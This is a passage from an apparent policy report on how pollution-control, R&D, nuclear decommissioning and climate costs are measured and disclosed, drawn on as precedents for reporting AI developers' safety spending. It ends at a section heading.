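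Their own approach is also vulnerable to reporting error. Reported spending varies much less within a plant than between plants, and if much of the within-plant variation is error, the estimate of α will be biased toward zero. They reply that such error cannot explain a negative result. That reply works for paper but doesn't settle the matter for steel, which both studies cover, because their estimate of α for steel was already close to zero. Still, the 95% confidence interval for steel runs from about $0.01 to $1.85 per reported dollar. The within-plant evidence seems more reliable, and it gives little support for hidden costs of $9 or $10, though it is too imprecise to correct any one industry's figures.

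### What the 2005 redesign tried to fix

When EPA redesigned the survey, it wanted to know whether plants understood the form. In 2005 the Census Bureau mailed a pilot version to 2,051 plants, and Becker and Shadbegian matched the replies from 444 of them to the same plants' answers from 1994. After adjusting for inflation, these plants reported operating costs, excluding depreciation, that were on average 21% lower than a decade earlier. Reported spending on wages and energy had risen by more than a quarter, but spending on contract work had fallen by 46% and on materials by 26%.

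Some of the decline may have been real. But the pilot form was less clear than the 1994 form about what belonged in those two categories, and Becker and Shadbegian suspected that plants were leaving things out. The final 2005 form therefore had reminders about incremental costs, and the guidelines were expanded with lists of what to include and exclude and many more worked examples.

The agencies also removed questions that plants could not answer. Many plants gave round figures such as 0%, 5%, 50% or 100% when asked what share of their spending went on hazardous pollutants, and some told interviewers they were guessing. But the agencies kept the question on product redesign, even though the Bureau did not intend to publish the answers. Without that question, refineries might have reported spending on cleaner fuel as pollution control, and one refinery had spent more than $100 million on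 such fuel in 2004.

The published totals for 2005 were still lower than those for 1994. In 2005 dollars, operating costs fell from $24.7 billion to $20.7 billion and capital expenditure from $10.0 billion to $5.9 billion. The survey has not run since, so no later round can help separate a real decline from a change in how plants answered.

### Which costs plants could separate

The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from a smaller test. Eighteen plants volunteered to complete a draft of the form for 2004. An engineer and an economist from RTI International, a research institute, then toured each plant and made their own estimates from equipment specifications, wage data and published prices. Gallaher and colleagues report the results, which cover only the costs that RTI had enough information to check:

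| Cost | Plants' figure ($ million) | RTI's estimate ($ million) | Share of reported cost RTI could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment equipment | 156.5 | 160.7 | 98% |
| Prevention equipment | 0.15 | 0.12 | 5% |
| Wages | 17.7 | 12.8 | 76% |
| Energy | 16.7 | 41.7 | 58% |
| Materials | 6.7 | 2.9 | 35% |
| Contract work | 4.8 | 3.1 | 20% |
| Cost offsets | 2.0 | 0.1 | 14% |

Plants measured spending on treatment equipment well. Many coded capital projects by purpose in their accounts, so staff could look up which ones were environmental. Payments to contractors and suppliers were also fairly easy to find. RTI thought those figures were probably sound, though it could verify only a minority of them and its own estimates tended to run low.

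Energy was the hardest cost to separate because plants rarely had a separate meter for pollution controls. Two power stations reported no electricity use for their controls, an omission RTI estimated at about $26 million. Without those two, the plants' energy total was close to RTI's, but partly because errors cancelled out. Fans that draw dusty air out of a workshop protect workers and also send the air to the baghouse that filters it. Some small plants counted all of the electricity for these fans as pollution control, and others counted none.

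Excluding the two power stations, individual plants reported operating costs that ranged from 19% to 295% of RTI's estimates. The Bureau could tolerate errors this large because it published only aggregates, in which such errors can cancel out. They matter much more for a single plant's figure, and would be unacceptable under a rule that made each company publish its own.

Prevention was the least certain category. RTI could check only 5% of the reported spending on prevention equipment, and several plants had put baghouses under prevention because the filters "prevented" dust from escaping. Respondents had correctly answered 88% of a short quiz on the definitions but had trouble applying them to their own equipment, so the final form said "treatment/capture" instead of "treatment".

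In 2005, prevention made up 36% of all reported capital expenditure on pollution control. The incremental rule gave plants a consistent way to estimate those costs, but it did not supply the price of a furnace they had not bought or headquarters' reason for choosing the one they had.

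## Research and development spending in company accounts and official surveys

The US government has surveyed companies about their research and development (R&D) since 1953, and US accounting rules have required them to publish their total R&D spending since 1974. R&D reporting is probably a closer precedent for AI than pollution control, because much of a frontier AI developer's safety work is research by salaried staff using computing power, not equipment such as a scrubber that an engineer can inspect.

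### Two ways to account for one project

Before 1974, a US company could charge R&D spending against profit at once or record it as an asset, so two companies with identical R&D spending could report different profits. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting standards, ended this choice with its Statement No. 2, which requires companies to charge R&D costs against profit in the year they incur them and to disclose the year's total. The FASB reasoned that the benefits of any one project were too uncertain to justify recording the spending as an asset.

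Japan made a similar change a generation later. Before 2000, it had no formal standard, and firms decided for themselves how to report R&D. A compulsory rule then required them to expense it. *R&D Accounting and Innovation Signaling* (Motohashi, Takada and Tseng, 2025) studies 1,916 Japanese firms that had produced inventions before 2000.

The US rule has exceptions. A laboratory building or machine with other future uses is still capital expenditure, and only its yearly depreciation counts as R&D. A company that writes software for sale starts recording the cost as an asset once it has shown that the product is technically feasible. Otherwise, the US total is close to what the company spent on R&D that year. It is also part of the financial statements, so an auditor checks it, unlike the environmental estimate under Item 101.

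Most other large economies use or closely follow the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004), known as IAS 38, divides a project into a research phase and a development phase. Companies charge research against profit immediately, as in the US. They must record development as an asset from the point at which they can demonstrate all of the following:

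- finishing the product or process is technically feasible
- they intend to finish it and use or sell it
- they are able to use or sell it
- it will probably bring economic benefits, for example because there is a market for it
- they have the money and other resources to finish it
- they can measure its development cost reliably

A company that cannot tell where research ended must treat the whole project as research. It also cannot reclassify past expenses as an asset.

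Suppose a company develops a valve that closes by itself when it senses a leak. It spends $8 million on research in the first year and $12 million in the second, when it spends $1 million a month. On July 1 of the second year, it meets the IAS 38 criteria. It then sells the valve for three years and spreads the cost of the asset evenly over them.

| Year | Spending ($ million) | Charged against profit, US rule | Charged against profit, IAS 38 |
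|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **20** | **20** | **20** |

In the second year, the company would charge $12 million under the US rule and $6 million under IAS 38 for the same work. A reader could still calculate the $12 million from the IAS 38 accounts, because the notes must show how much the company added to its assets through internal development. But the $6 million charge depends on when management thought the valve had become feasible. If management had chosen October 1, the charge would have been $9 million.

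Safety research would often stay an expense under either standard. A study of how chlorine corrodes pipes may never produce anything the company can sell, so the company would struggle to show a probable economic benefit. The treatment of compliance costs is less clear. In 2009 the IASB's interpretations committee received a request for guidance on the costs of complying with REACH, the EU law that makes manufacturers register chemicals and document their hazards. The committee declined because it thought IAS 38 already gave companies enough guidance.

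### What a single total leaves out

Suppose the valve maker's US accounts show $60 million of R&D in the second year. The company spent $12 million of that on the leak-sensing valve and $48 million on making ordinary valves cheaper. The accounts would show the same total if those amounts were reversed. Neither standard requires a company to list its projects or state their purpose, and companies have good reason to keep that information from competitors.

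The total also depends on where research stops and routine engineering begins. Statement No. 2 excludes quality control during commercial production, trouble-shooting when production breaks down, and routine improvements to existing products. Designing the leak-sensing valve is therefore R&D, while testing each finished valve for leaks is a production cost, even though both reduce the chance of an accident. Engineers who do both must divide their time between them, and the company then adds a reasonable share of its overheads. PACE respondents faced much the same task, with far more official guidance.

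### Companies that report nothing

About half of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange report no R&D figure, not even a zero, according to *Innovation disclosure in times of uncertainty*. Some may have too little R&D to matter, some may be unable to separate it from general expenses, and some may pay little attention to a weakly enforced requirement.

A blank for R&D spending in a 10-K is as ambiguous as a blank on environmental matters was for GAO's reviewers, but researchers can check it independently against public patent records. *Missing R&D* (Koh and Reeb, 2015) found that 10.5% of firms with a blank had filed for and received patents, 14 times the rate among firms that reported zero (under 1%). A reported zero therefore usually means little or no patented invention, while a blank is a much less reliable sign of it.

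Patenting firms that left R&D blank had patent filings that resembled those of all but the heaviest-patenting 5–10% of firms that reported R&D. *Mismeasuring Innovation Around the World* gives a similar result from a sample covering 29 countries, in which firms that had patents but reported no R&D averaged 23.69 patents a year, against 25.73 for firms with positive R&D spending.

A patent does not prove that a firm with no reported R&D broke the disclosure rule, because the research may have cost little or been done years earlier. But Koh and Reeb looked at firms that had to change auditor for reasons outside their control, and found that patenting firms that had left R&D blank in their accounts became more likely to report it afterwards. Changing auditor does not by itself lead a firm to start doing research, so the most likely explanation is that some of these firms had R&D all along and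 that reporting it depended partly on the auditor.

The patent test also misses firms that keep their inventions secret, so 10.5% is probably a low estimate of the share of blanks that conceal some research. *Deleting Unreported Innovation* (Koh, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) tested six ways of handling firms with no visible innovation. Counting their innovation as zero could bias the results, even with a marker to flag these firms, and so could leaving the firms out. The paper recommends multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values and combines the results.

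A safety spending rule could more simply prevent blanks by requiring companies to enter a figure, even if it is zero. Each company would then have made a statement that someone could later show to be false.

### The new US rule on breaking down expenses

US companies will soon have to say more about what makes up their R&D expense. FASB's *ASU 2024-03* (2024) requires public companies to break down the main expense lines in their income statement in a note. Investors had asked for this detail on lines such as cost of sales and R&D, as Deloitte's *FASB Issues Final Standard on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)* explains, partly so that they could compare companies. For each line, a company must give the amounts of five kinds of cost that it contains:

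- purchases of inventory
- employee compensation
- depreciation
- amortization of intangible assets, which is the equivalent of depreciation for things like patents
- depreciation and similar charges in oil and gas production

The remainder goes into "other items", which the company must describe in words. The rule applies to fiscal years beginning after December 15, 2026, according to EY's *Technical Line* (2024), so companies with a December year-end will first publish the note in early 2028. Their quarterly reports must include it from the first quarter of 2028.

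The valve maker might split its $60 million into $35 million of compensation, $5 million of depreciation, $1 million of amortization and $19 million of other items. Readers would learn that it relies more on staff than on equipment, but not whether those staff worked on reducing leaks or making cheaper valves, because the rule sorts costs by what the company bought rather than by purpose.

The rule also does not change what counts as R&D. Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* notes that companies keep their existing expense lines and follow the existing rules on recognizing and measuring costs. A company that includes R&D in a broader line, such as administrative expenses, can still do so and will break down only the broader line.

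Spending on computing power would be especially hard to track. An AI developer that owns its chips would report part of their cost as depreciation. If it pays a cloud provider for computing instead, that cost would usually appear under "other items", outside the five categories. Two developers that used the same amount of computing for research could therefore publish very different breakdowns.

### How the Frascati Manual defines R&D

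Government statisticians needed a more detailed definition than accountants did, because they wanted totals that they could compare across countries. The standard one is in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). The OECD is an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and its experts agreed the first version in 1963 in the Italian town of Frascati. The current edition is the seventh. It defines R&D as creative and systematic work to increase the stock of knowledge or to find new applications for existing knowledge, and an activity has to satisfy five criteria to count. The leak-sensing valve would probably pass:

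| Criterion | What it means | The valve project |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | It aims at findings that are new to the industry | No manufacturer senses leaks this way |
| Creative | It starts from original ideas that are not obvious | Engineers adapt a sensor from another field |
| Uncertain | Nobody can be sure of the result, the cost or the time needed | The sensor may fail in hot chlorine |
| Systematic | Someone plans it, budgets for it and keeps records | The team has a test plan and a budget |
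| Transferable or reproducible | Others could use or repeat the results | Another laboratory could repeat the tests |

If the company took apart a competitor's valve and copied it, the work might be expensive and difficult, but it would not be novel.

The manual divides R&D into basic research, which has no particular application in view; applied research, which has a practical aim; and experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to make new or better products and processes. Of the three, experimental development is the easiest for companies to confuse with ordinary business. The Estonian Research Council's *Defining Experimental Development* (2019) explains that it is only one possible stage of product development and ends when the five criteria no longer apply. A carmaker is doing experimental development when it tests whether an unfamiliar technology will work in a new model.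 Once it knows the answer, any remaining engineering to prepare the car for sale is not R&D.

Principles at this level leave plenty of doubtful cases, so the OECD's *Frascati Manual* also has specific rulings. Several of them concern safety:

| Activity | Does it count as R&D? |
|---|---|
| Building and testing a prototype | Yes |
| Trial production | Only full-scale testing that leads to further design and engineering |
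| Drug trials before approval (phases 1 to 3) | Yes |
| Drug trials after approval (phase 4) | Only if they bring a further scientific or technological advance |
| Routine tests | No, even if R&D staff carry them out |
| Routine compliance with inspections, standards and regulations | No |
| Inventing a new security or encryption technique | Yes |
| Checking software security by standard methods | No |

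Software development counts as R&D only if completing the project depends on a scientific or technological advance and the project aims to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty. Developing a more efficient algorithm based on a new technique qualifies. Writing a payroll program with known methods and existing tools doesn't, and neither does adding user features to an existing program. Fixing bugs counts only before experimental development ends.

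Many people work on R&D for only part of the year, so the manual measures staff in full-time equivalents, which are the hours people spend on R&D divided by the hours in a normal working year. If four engineers spend all their time on research and six spend half, the company has ten R&D employees by headcount but seven full-time equivalents.

The manual also separates R&D that a company performs itself from R&D that it pays others to do. If a drug company pays an outside laboratory $5 million for a study, the laboratory performed $5 million of R&D and the drug company funded it. Adding both figures would count the study twice, so statisticians build national totals from the R&D that each organization performed.

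### The US survey and its latest total

The US applies these ideas through an annual survey of businesses. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has sponsored it since 1953 through what is now the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). According to NSF, the Census Bureau has collected the responses since 1957. Responses are compulsory and confidential, as they were for PACE. Researchers with approved projects can use the underlying data, but only in secure facilities.

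For 2023 the Bureau sampled 46,000 companies to represent 1.16 million, and 71% responded, according to NCSES. Each company has one coordinator, who passes sections of the form to accountants, personnel staff and research managers. Several hundred automated checks then test for arithmetic errors, contradictions and unusual values, and the Bureau contacts companies about answers that need correcting.

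NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* breaks down the 2023 total as follows:

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| **R&D that businesses performed in the US** | **722** |
| Basic research | 43 |
| Applied research | 110 |
| Development | 568 |
| Paid for by the company itself | 635 |
| Paid for by others | 86 |

Development, the category whose boundary is hardest to draw, was 79% of the total. The $86 billion from others included $32 billion from the federal government. Businesses had about 2.1 million R&D employees by headcount, or 2.0 million full-time equivalents.

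The $722 billion excludes $38 billion that companies spent on buildings, equipment and other assets for R&D, but it includes depreciation on such assets. So, as with PACE, adding the two series together over several years would count some spending twice.

The latest total is $765 billion for 2024, according to SSTI's *Useful Stats*, about 6% more than the published figure for 2023. The survey ended with the 2024 round, and the broader Annual Business Survey now collects the same data, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD)*.

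After seventy years of practice, companies still interpret the definition of R&D differently. NCSES lists these differences as a known source of error but has no measure of how large the error is. During the 2023 round, some companies reviewed their reporting and removed spending that did not meet the definition, which lowered the 2023 total by what NCSES calls a meaningful amount. The agency did not revise earlier years, so part of any change between 2022 and 2023 comes from these corrections.

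### The same companies, two different figures

Many companies report R&D spending both to the Census Bureau and to investors. In 1999 the economists Bronwyn Hall and William Long compared the two figures for 1991 and 1992, using the confidential survey answers. According to the National Academies' *Measuring Research and Development Expenditures in the U.S. Economy* (2005), they found that the figures differed for three reasons: companies used their fiscal year in one report and the calendar year in the other, they did not always treat R&D abroad the same way, and they applied different definitions, sometimes unintentionally.

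There can be large differences between a company's 10-K and its survey answer even if it makes no mistake. Suppose its 10-K for the year to June 1992 shows $100 million of R&D, including $20 million at a laboratory in Germany. The survey covers only work in the US, which leaves $80 million. The survey uses the calendar year, which adds $4 million because spending was rising. The company also did $10 million of research for the Defense Department, which counts in the survey but not as the company's own R&D under Statement No. 2. Its survey answer is $94 million. The two totals differ by only $6 million because most of the $34 million in adjustments cancel out.

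An earlier comparison suggests that differences between survey data and company accounts also cancel out across companies. *A comparison of Census/NSF R&D data vs. Compustat R&D data* (1989) used survey data instead of figures from company accounts in financial models for 1975 to 1982. The overall results did not differ significantly, but those for certain industries and years did.

Differences in timing and geography are easy to correct if a company states which year and which countries it covered, but differences in definition are harder. According to NSF, the survey form at the time limited R&D to the hard sciences and engineering, so a company that counted social science research in its accounts should have left it out of the survey. Hall and Long interviewed a small number of firms to find out how such differences arose, but confidentiality prevented them from publishing detailed tables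 by industry and cause. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much each cause contributed.

The National Academies also complained in the same report that little was known about who in each firm answered the survey, what those people knew, or how they gathered the figures.

### Could the manual define safety research?

The figures for safety computing quoted at the start, Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20%, are not based on a common definition. The Frascati Manual shows that organizations with different accounts can at least use the same definition, with published rulings on doubtful cases. But its criteria identify only research, so they would leave out much safety work.

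Consider a hypothetical AI developer that uses $100 million of computing in a year:

| Use | $ million |
|---|---|
| Inventing a way to detect deception in models | 10 |
| Running established safety tests on each new model | 15 |
| Developing a new training method that makes models both more useful and less harmful | 30 |
| Other work on making models more capable | 45 |

The deception work meets all five criteria. The established tests are routine and would not count, just as standard security checks on software do not. The new training method is R&D, but whether it is safety research depends on how the rule treats joint costs. The developer's safety research is therefore $10 million or $40 million, and its safety spending could be as much as $55 million. A rule based only on the manual would leave out the $15 million of testing, which may be the work outsiders most want to know about. To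 include it, the rule would need a separate line for routine safety work.

The manual's treatment of drug trials is a useful model for the boundary between the two lines. Trials before approval count as research and development, and later ones usually do not, so the boundary is an event with a clear date. The release of an AI model could serve the same purpose, with testing before release on one line and monitoring afterwards on the other. This boundary would be less clear than drug approval, because developers often use a model internally before they release it and keep changing it afterwards.

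Somebody would also have to keep the rulings up to date. The manual has gone through seven editions in 52 years, but rulings on AI would need revising far more often, because a technique novel enough to be AI safety research one year may be a routine test the next.

Statisticians first establish that something is R&D, then classify it by purpose. In odd-numbered years, the US survey has asked how much R&D went to areas such as defense, health and environmental protection. The environmental category covers research that PACE excluded. The survey also asks about technologies such as AI. Businesses spent $37 billion on AI research in 2022, or 5% of their R&D, according to NSF's *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise*. A question about AI safety would fit easily into this format, but there are so few frontier developers that the Census Bureau might have to withhold the results.

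Classifying research by purpose would not settle how to count the $30 million training method. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, it would count as capabilities research, while a company that wanted to look careful would call it safety. It may be better to let a project have both labels and report the overlap separately. The developer would then report $10 million for research that serves only safety and $30 million for research that serves both safety and capabilities, and readers could decide how to count the second amount.

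Even in a confidential survey, where a large figure brings no publicity, some companies included spending that did not qualify. A developer would have much more reason to read the definition generously if its safety figure were published, because customers, regulators and potential recruits would see it. An auditor could limit such generous readings only if the developer kept project records and timesheets showing what its researchers worked on and what its chips were used for, and recorded the purpose of each project before anyone knew the total.

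## Nuclear decommissioning fund reports

After a nuclear reactor closes for good and stops earning money, its owner must remove the radioactive equipment, clean up the site and send the waste to a licensed burial ground. This work, called decommissioning, usually costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Because an owner that has gone bankrupt by then could leave the job to the public, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, sets a minimum amount for decommissioning and makes owners show that they have the money or will have it in time.

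Before 1988, a nuclear plant's owner only had to certify that it would have enough money to decommission the plant, according to GAO. A rule adopted that year made owners commit to a specific amount and a method of funding it, but did not require regular reports. A decade later, GAO found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not know whether owners were saving enough. By then, the NRC had decided to require a report every two years, starting in March 1999, because it expected states to deregulate electricity. A utility with regulated prices can usually recover a shortfall from its customers, but a company selling power in a competitive market may not be able to.

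### How the NRC sets the minimum

The rule is section 50.75 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*. It starts with an amount in January 1986 dollars that depends on the type of reactor and its thermal power, meaning the heat it produces:

| Thermal power (megawatts) | Pressurized water reactor | Boiling water reactor |
|---|---|---|
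| 3,400 or more | $105 million | $135 million |
| 1,200 to 3,400 | $75 million plus $8,800 per megawatt | $104 million plus $9,000 per megawatt |
| Under 1,200 | $85.6 million | $114.8 million |

Boiling water reactors cost more partly because steam from the core goes straight to the turbine and contaminates it. In a pressurized water reactor, the water from the core heats a separate loop that makes the steam.

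The owner then updates the amount every year:

minimum = 1986 amount × (0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B)

L, E and B are the current costs of labor, energy and waste burial as multiples of their January 1986 levels. L also covers materials and services, and E includes fuel for transporting waste. The weights are each category's approximate share of the original cost estimates. For the pressurized water reactor that engineers used as a model, burial was $22.5 million of the estimated $103.5 million, or 22%.

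Short and Toyooka's *Report on Waste Burial Charges* applies the formula to a large pressurized water reactor in Texas that buries all its waste in the state. By early 2024, labor in the South cost 3.20 times as much as in 1986. Electricity cost 2.629 times as much and fuel 4.400 times as much. Weighting electricity at 58% and fuel at 42% gives an energy factor of 3.373. Burial at the Texas site cost 6.650 times the 1986 benchmark.

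0.65 × 3.20 + 0.13 × 3.373 + 0.22 × 6.650 = 3.981

$105 million × 3.981 = $418 million

NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report* lists almost the same minimum, $416.5 million, for each of the four reactors in Texas. The small difference probably comes from different price data.

The choice of burial site can affect the minimum funding amount more than anything about the reactor. With the same labor and energy factors, the minimum for a large pressurized water reactor in South Carolina would be $1.17 billion if the owner buried all the waste at the site in that state, but only about $560 million if the owner sent most of it to a cheaper site in Utah. Owners decide which assumption best fits their situation. The listed minimum for the Catawba reactors in South Carolina is $559 million each, which matches the cheaper option.

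### Where the money can be

An owner can deposit the full cost of decommissioning before the reactor starts operating, or build up a fund over the reactor's life. It can also use a surety bond, insurance, a guarantee from its parent company, or contracts that oblige its electricity customers to pay. Most owners use a trust fund. A fund built up gradually is enough on its own only if the owner can recover the cost through regulated prices or a charge that customers cannot avoid. Otherwise, the owner needs a guarantee or equivalent to cover the rest.

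The trust must be separate from the owner's other assets and outside the owner's control. If the owner is not a regulated utility, the NRC also restricts the trust's investments in nuclear companies. Until decommissioning starts, the trustee generally cannot pay for anything except the fund's running costs without first giving the NRC 30 working days to object.

Owners can count future investment earnings toward the required minimum, normally at up to 2% a year above inflation. At that rate, $100 million would count as about $149 million if the reactor had 20 years left to run. The assumption matters most for new reactors. Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia had $38.6 million in its fund at the end of 2024, against a minimum of $549 million. In 37 years, 2% growth would turn that into about $80 million, so most of the money must still come from contributions or higher returns. The NRC accepts this because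 the owners have decades left to pay in.

### What owners report and what the NRC checks

By March 31 of every second year, the owner of an operating reactor must report:

- the amount it needs and the amount it has
- how much it still plans to collect each year
- its assumptions about rising costs and investment earnings
- any customer contracts it is relying on
- changes to its funding method or trust agreement

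The report becomes annual when a reactor is within five years of closing, or when its owner is involved in a merger. About five years before closing, the owner must also submit a preliminary cost estimate for that plant. After the reactor closes, the owner also reports each year what it has spent on decommissioning and what the remaining work will cost. These later reports show actual spending, while the earlier ones mostly show savings.

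GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2012) describes how NRC staff review the reports. They first compare the money in the owner's fund with the amount required. If the money falls short, they project how it will grow through the decommissioning period and add any guarantees. If a shortfall remains, a second reviewer checks the finding, and the NRC may ask the owner for more information. The owner must correct the shortfall by the time its next report is due, and the NRC can change the owner's schedule of payments into the fund.

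The NRC has also checked reported fund balances against bank statements. Its staff did 136 of these reviews between April 2008 and October 2010, and officials told GAO that they had found no owner overstating its fund. But on 49 of the review forms, the reviewer had ticked both "yes" and "no" or neither, so the record was weaker than the officials' account suggested. The NRC later wrote a nine-step procedure for these checks, and in 2015 it decided to do them only as needed, according to GAO. It leaves it to the banking regulators who examine the trustees to check compliance with the investment restrictions.

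### The shortfalls after the 2008 market fall

In its 2009 review, the NRC found that the decommissioning funds for 27 of the 104 operating reactors were short by a total of more than $2.4 billion, or about $90 million each on average. The funds had lost value as stock markets fell sharply.

All of these gaps had closed by March 2011, according to a letter from the NRC's chair to Congressman Edward Markey (Macfarlane 2012). Some funds recovered with the market. Some owners provided further guarantees, and the owners of two reactors obtained higher electricity rates. Others postponed the start of decommissioning to give their funds longer to grow, which the rules allow because owners generally have 60 years after closure to finish the work. Postponement closes a gap without adding money to the fund, and it relies on the fund earning the assumed returns.

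The NRC's staff proposed making owners top up their funds every year instead of every two years. In October 2010 the commissioners rejected the proposal by four votes to one, with the majority citing the market downturn. The dissenter, then-chair Gregory Jaczko, argued that a market fall should not excuse an owner from a funding rule, since it would not excuse one from a safety rule.

### The latest results

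The most recent review, *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding* (Kock, 2026), found no shortfalls. The funds for all 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion at the end of 2024. Funds for the 23 reactors already in decommissioning held another $11.5 billion, and the owners of those reactors also met the requirements.

Rising stock prices explain much of this. Callan, an investment consultancy, found that decommissioning funds grew by more than 23% in the two years to 2024, from 82.5% of total estimated costs to almost 100%. The fund for Arkansas Nuclear One's first reactor rose over the same period from $659 million, as listed in NRC's *2023 Decommissioning Funding Status Report*, to $879 million. The reactor's minimum is identical to the dollar in both years. This is probably a clerical error, because the minimum for the second reactor at the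 same site fell by $20 million. The fund is well above the minimum either way, so the error would be harmless here.

A fund can be found to have no shortfall even if it is projected to hold less than the listed cost at closure. The projected fund for the Perry reactor in Ohio was $652 million at closure, against a minimum of $697 million. An owner using the formula can also count earnings during the first seven years of dismantling on money it has not yet spent. If Perry's owner spread the spending evenly over seven years and the remaining money earned 2% a year, about $651 million would be enough.

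Beaver Valley Unit 1 in Pennsylvania has a much larger gap. Its fund is projected to hold $415 million at closure, against a site-specific cost estimate of $921 million. At 2% a year, the money would take about 40 years to grow to the full cost, even if the owner spent none of it on looking after the closed plant. Only an owner that submits a site-specific estimate, rather than using the formula, can count earnings during a long period of safe storage, when the radioactivity declines before dismantling begins. The formula minimum for Beaver Valley Unit 2 is $550 million, and if Unit 1's is similar, its owner may find it easier to satisfy the NRC with the higher site-specific estimate.

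### Does the formula understate the cost?

The formula is based on engineering studies published in 1978 and 1980, before anyone had dismantled a large commercial reactor. The NRC commissioned new studies in the 1990s but did not use them to update the formula, according to a later reassessment for the NRC.

For its 2012 report, GAO found 12 reactors that had both a formula amount and a detailed site-specific estimate from the same year. After GAO removed costs that the formula is not meant to cover, the formula amounts were between 57% and 103% of the site-specific estimates, and 76% or less for five of the reactors. In the worst case, the formula amount was $474 million for a reactor whose owner expected to need $836 million. The 12 formula amounts total about 81% of the detailed estimates. The spread is wide enough to take seriously, although the reactors may not represent the whole industry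 because GAO used those for which it could get both numbers.

The formula amount is also lower than site-specific estimates in more recent figures. The formula gives about $570 million for each of the large pressurized water reactors at Palo Verde in Arizona. The owner's site-specific estimates for the two large pressurized water reactors at Diablo Canyon in California are $1.38 billion and $1.29 billion. Differences between the plants may explain part of the gap.

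The formula also excludes the costs of removing spent fuel and demolishing buildings that are not radioactive, an omission that GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1988) criticized a month after the NRC published the original rule. According to Macfarlane's letter, it leaves out property taxes and the cleanup of contaminated soil as well. Owners still have to pay these costs, and a fund that meets the NRC's minimum may not cover them.

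The NRC replied that the formula is a planning tool for the early part of a reactor's life, when nobody can predict the cost accurately. Owners must produce a better estimate about five years before closure, while they still have time to save more. Macfarlane pointed out that every power reactor that had closed by 2012 had been able to pay for its decommissioning. GAO answered that the formula is still a cost estimate, because the NRC treats its result as the minimum an owner needs.

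The NRC's argument is reasonable for a reactor that closes on schedule but weaker for one that closes early, because the owner may not produce a detailed estimate until two years after the reactor stops earning money. The record of successful funding is reassuring, but it exists partly because some utilities could raise their prices.

GAO had also asked the NRC to define "bulk" in its claim that the formula covers the bulk of the cost. In 2014 officials said it meant the low end of the range of likely costs. The NRC then reviewed the formula and decided not to revise it. In 2022 the NRC still put the typical cost at $300 million to $400 million, the range GAO had quoted in 1999, but the lowest minimum for any operating reactor at the end of 2024 was $416 million.

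### Why the NRC can enforce it

The NRC can tell when an owner has fallen short because the rule specifies a minimum amount. Item 101 sets no minimum, so a low figure or a blank may be legal. Outsiders can also check the nuclear minimum using only the reactor's type, power and location, the owner's assumption about waste burial, and published price data.

The reported fund balance is reliable because a trustee holds the money in a separate trust. The NRC can check the balance against a bank statement, and the owner cannot quietly spend the money on something else. The fixed reporting date prevents owners from delaying a report until the market improves. The NRC has strong leverage over owners because it also licenses their reactors.

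Decommissioning is unusually easy to regulate in this way. The work starts after production has ended, so the two share few costs that would need to be divided. The NRC also knows roughly what the work must achieve, because it has set the level of radioactivity at which it will end a license. But the method depends on familiar reactor designs. Short and Toyooka do not expect the formula to apply directly to small modular reactors or other advanced types, and at the time of their writing the NRC was still working out how to estimate decommissioning costs for those reactors.

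Readers can also learn very little from the figure about safety while a reactor is running. Two reactors of the same type and size in the same region can have the same minimum even if one has twice as many safety staff. Their funds can grow by a third in two years because share prices rose. Careless operation could contaminate the soil and raise the eventual cost, but the formula does not include that added cost, so the owner's required savings would not change.

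## Climate expenditure footnotes in the SEC's 2024 rule

The SEC's 2024 climate rule would have required companies to report what severe weather had cost them, and what they had spent on carbon offsets and renewable energy certificates, in a note to their audited financial statements. The SEC would have relied on auditors to check these figures, whereas the NRC can trust the balance of a decommissioning fund because a trustee holds the money. The SEC adopted the rule in March 2024 by three votes to two and suspended it a month later, so no company ever had to publish the note.

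Most of the footnote would have covered the cost of damage rather than safety spending. A company would have reported what it paid to repair a factory after a flood, but generally not what it paid for a flood wall beforehand. The SEC first proposed including preventive spending too, then moved it to the unaudited part of the filing.

### What the note would have contained

The requirements were in a new Article 14 of Regulation S-X, which Free Writings' *Regulation S-X Disclosure Requirements* (2024) reprints. A company would have added up its weather costs for the year in two separate totals:

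| | Costs in the income statement | Costs on the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Expenses and losses, such as cleanup, repairs and destroyed assets | Capitalized costs and charges, such as replacement equipment and write-downs |
| Disclose if the total is at least | 1% of pretax profit or loss | 1% of shareholders' equity |
| No disclosure if the total is under | $100,000 | $500,000 |

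Shareholders' equity is what a company owns minus what it owes. Both percentages apply to absolute values, so a company that lost $40 million would have had the same threshold as one that earned $40 million. Companies would also have had to say where in their financial statements the costs appeared and explain the main judgments behind them.

The SEC's rule would have required a company to report its spending on carbon offsets or renewable energy certificates, however small, if either was a material part of its plan to meet a climate target it had disclosed. A carbon offset represents a cut in emissions, or a removal of carbon, that a company pays for elsewhere. A renewable energy certificate represents a quantity of renewable electricity that someone has generated.

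Suppose a company starts the year with $1 million of offsets on its balance sheet, buys another $3 million, uses $2 million, and writes off $0.5 million after a fire destroys a forest project. Under the rule, it would have reported all of these amounts and a closing balance of $1.5 million. Readers could check that the figures add up, which they cannot do with a forecast under Item 101.

Companies would also have had to say whether severe weather or their climate targets had materially affected the estimates in their accounts, such as the expected life of a coastal factory, but they would only have had to describe the effect.

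### A boatbuilder hit by a hurricane

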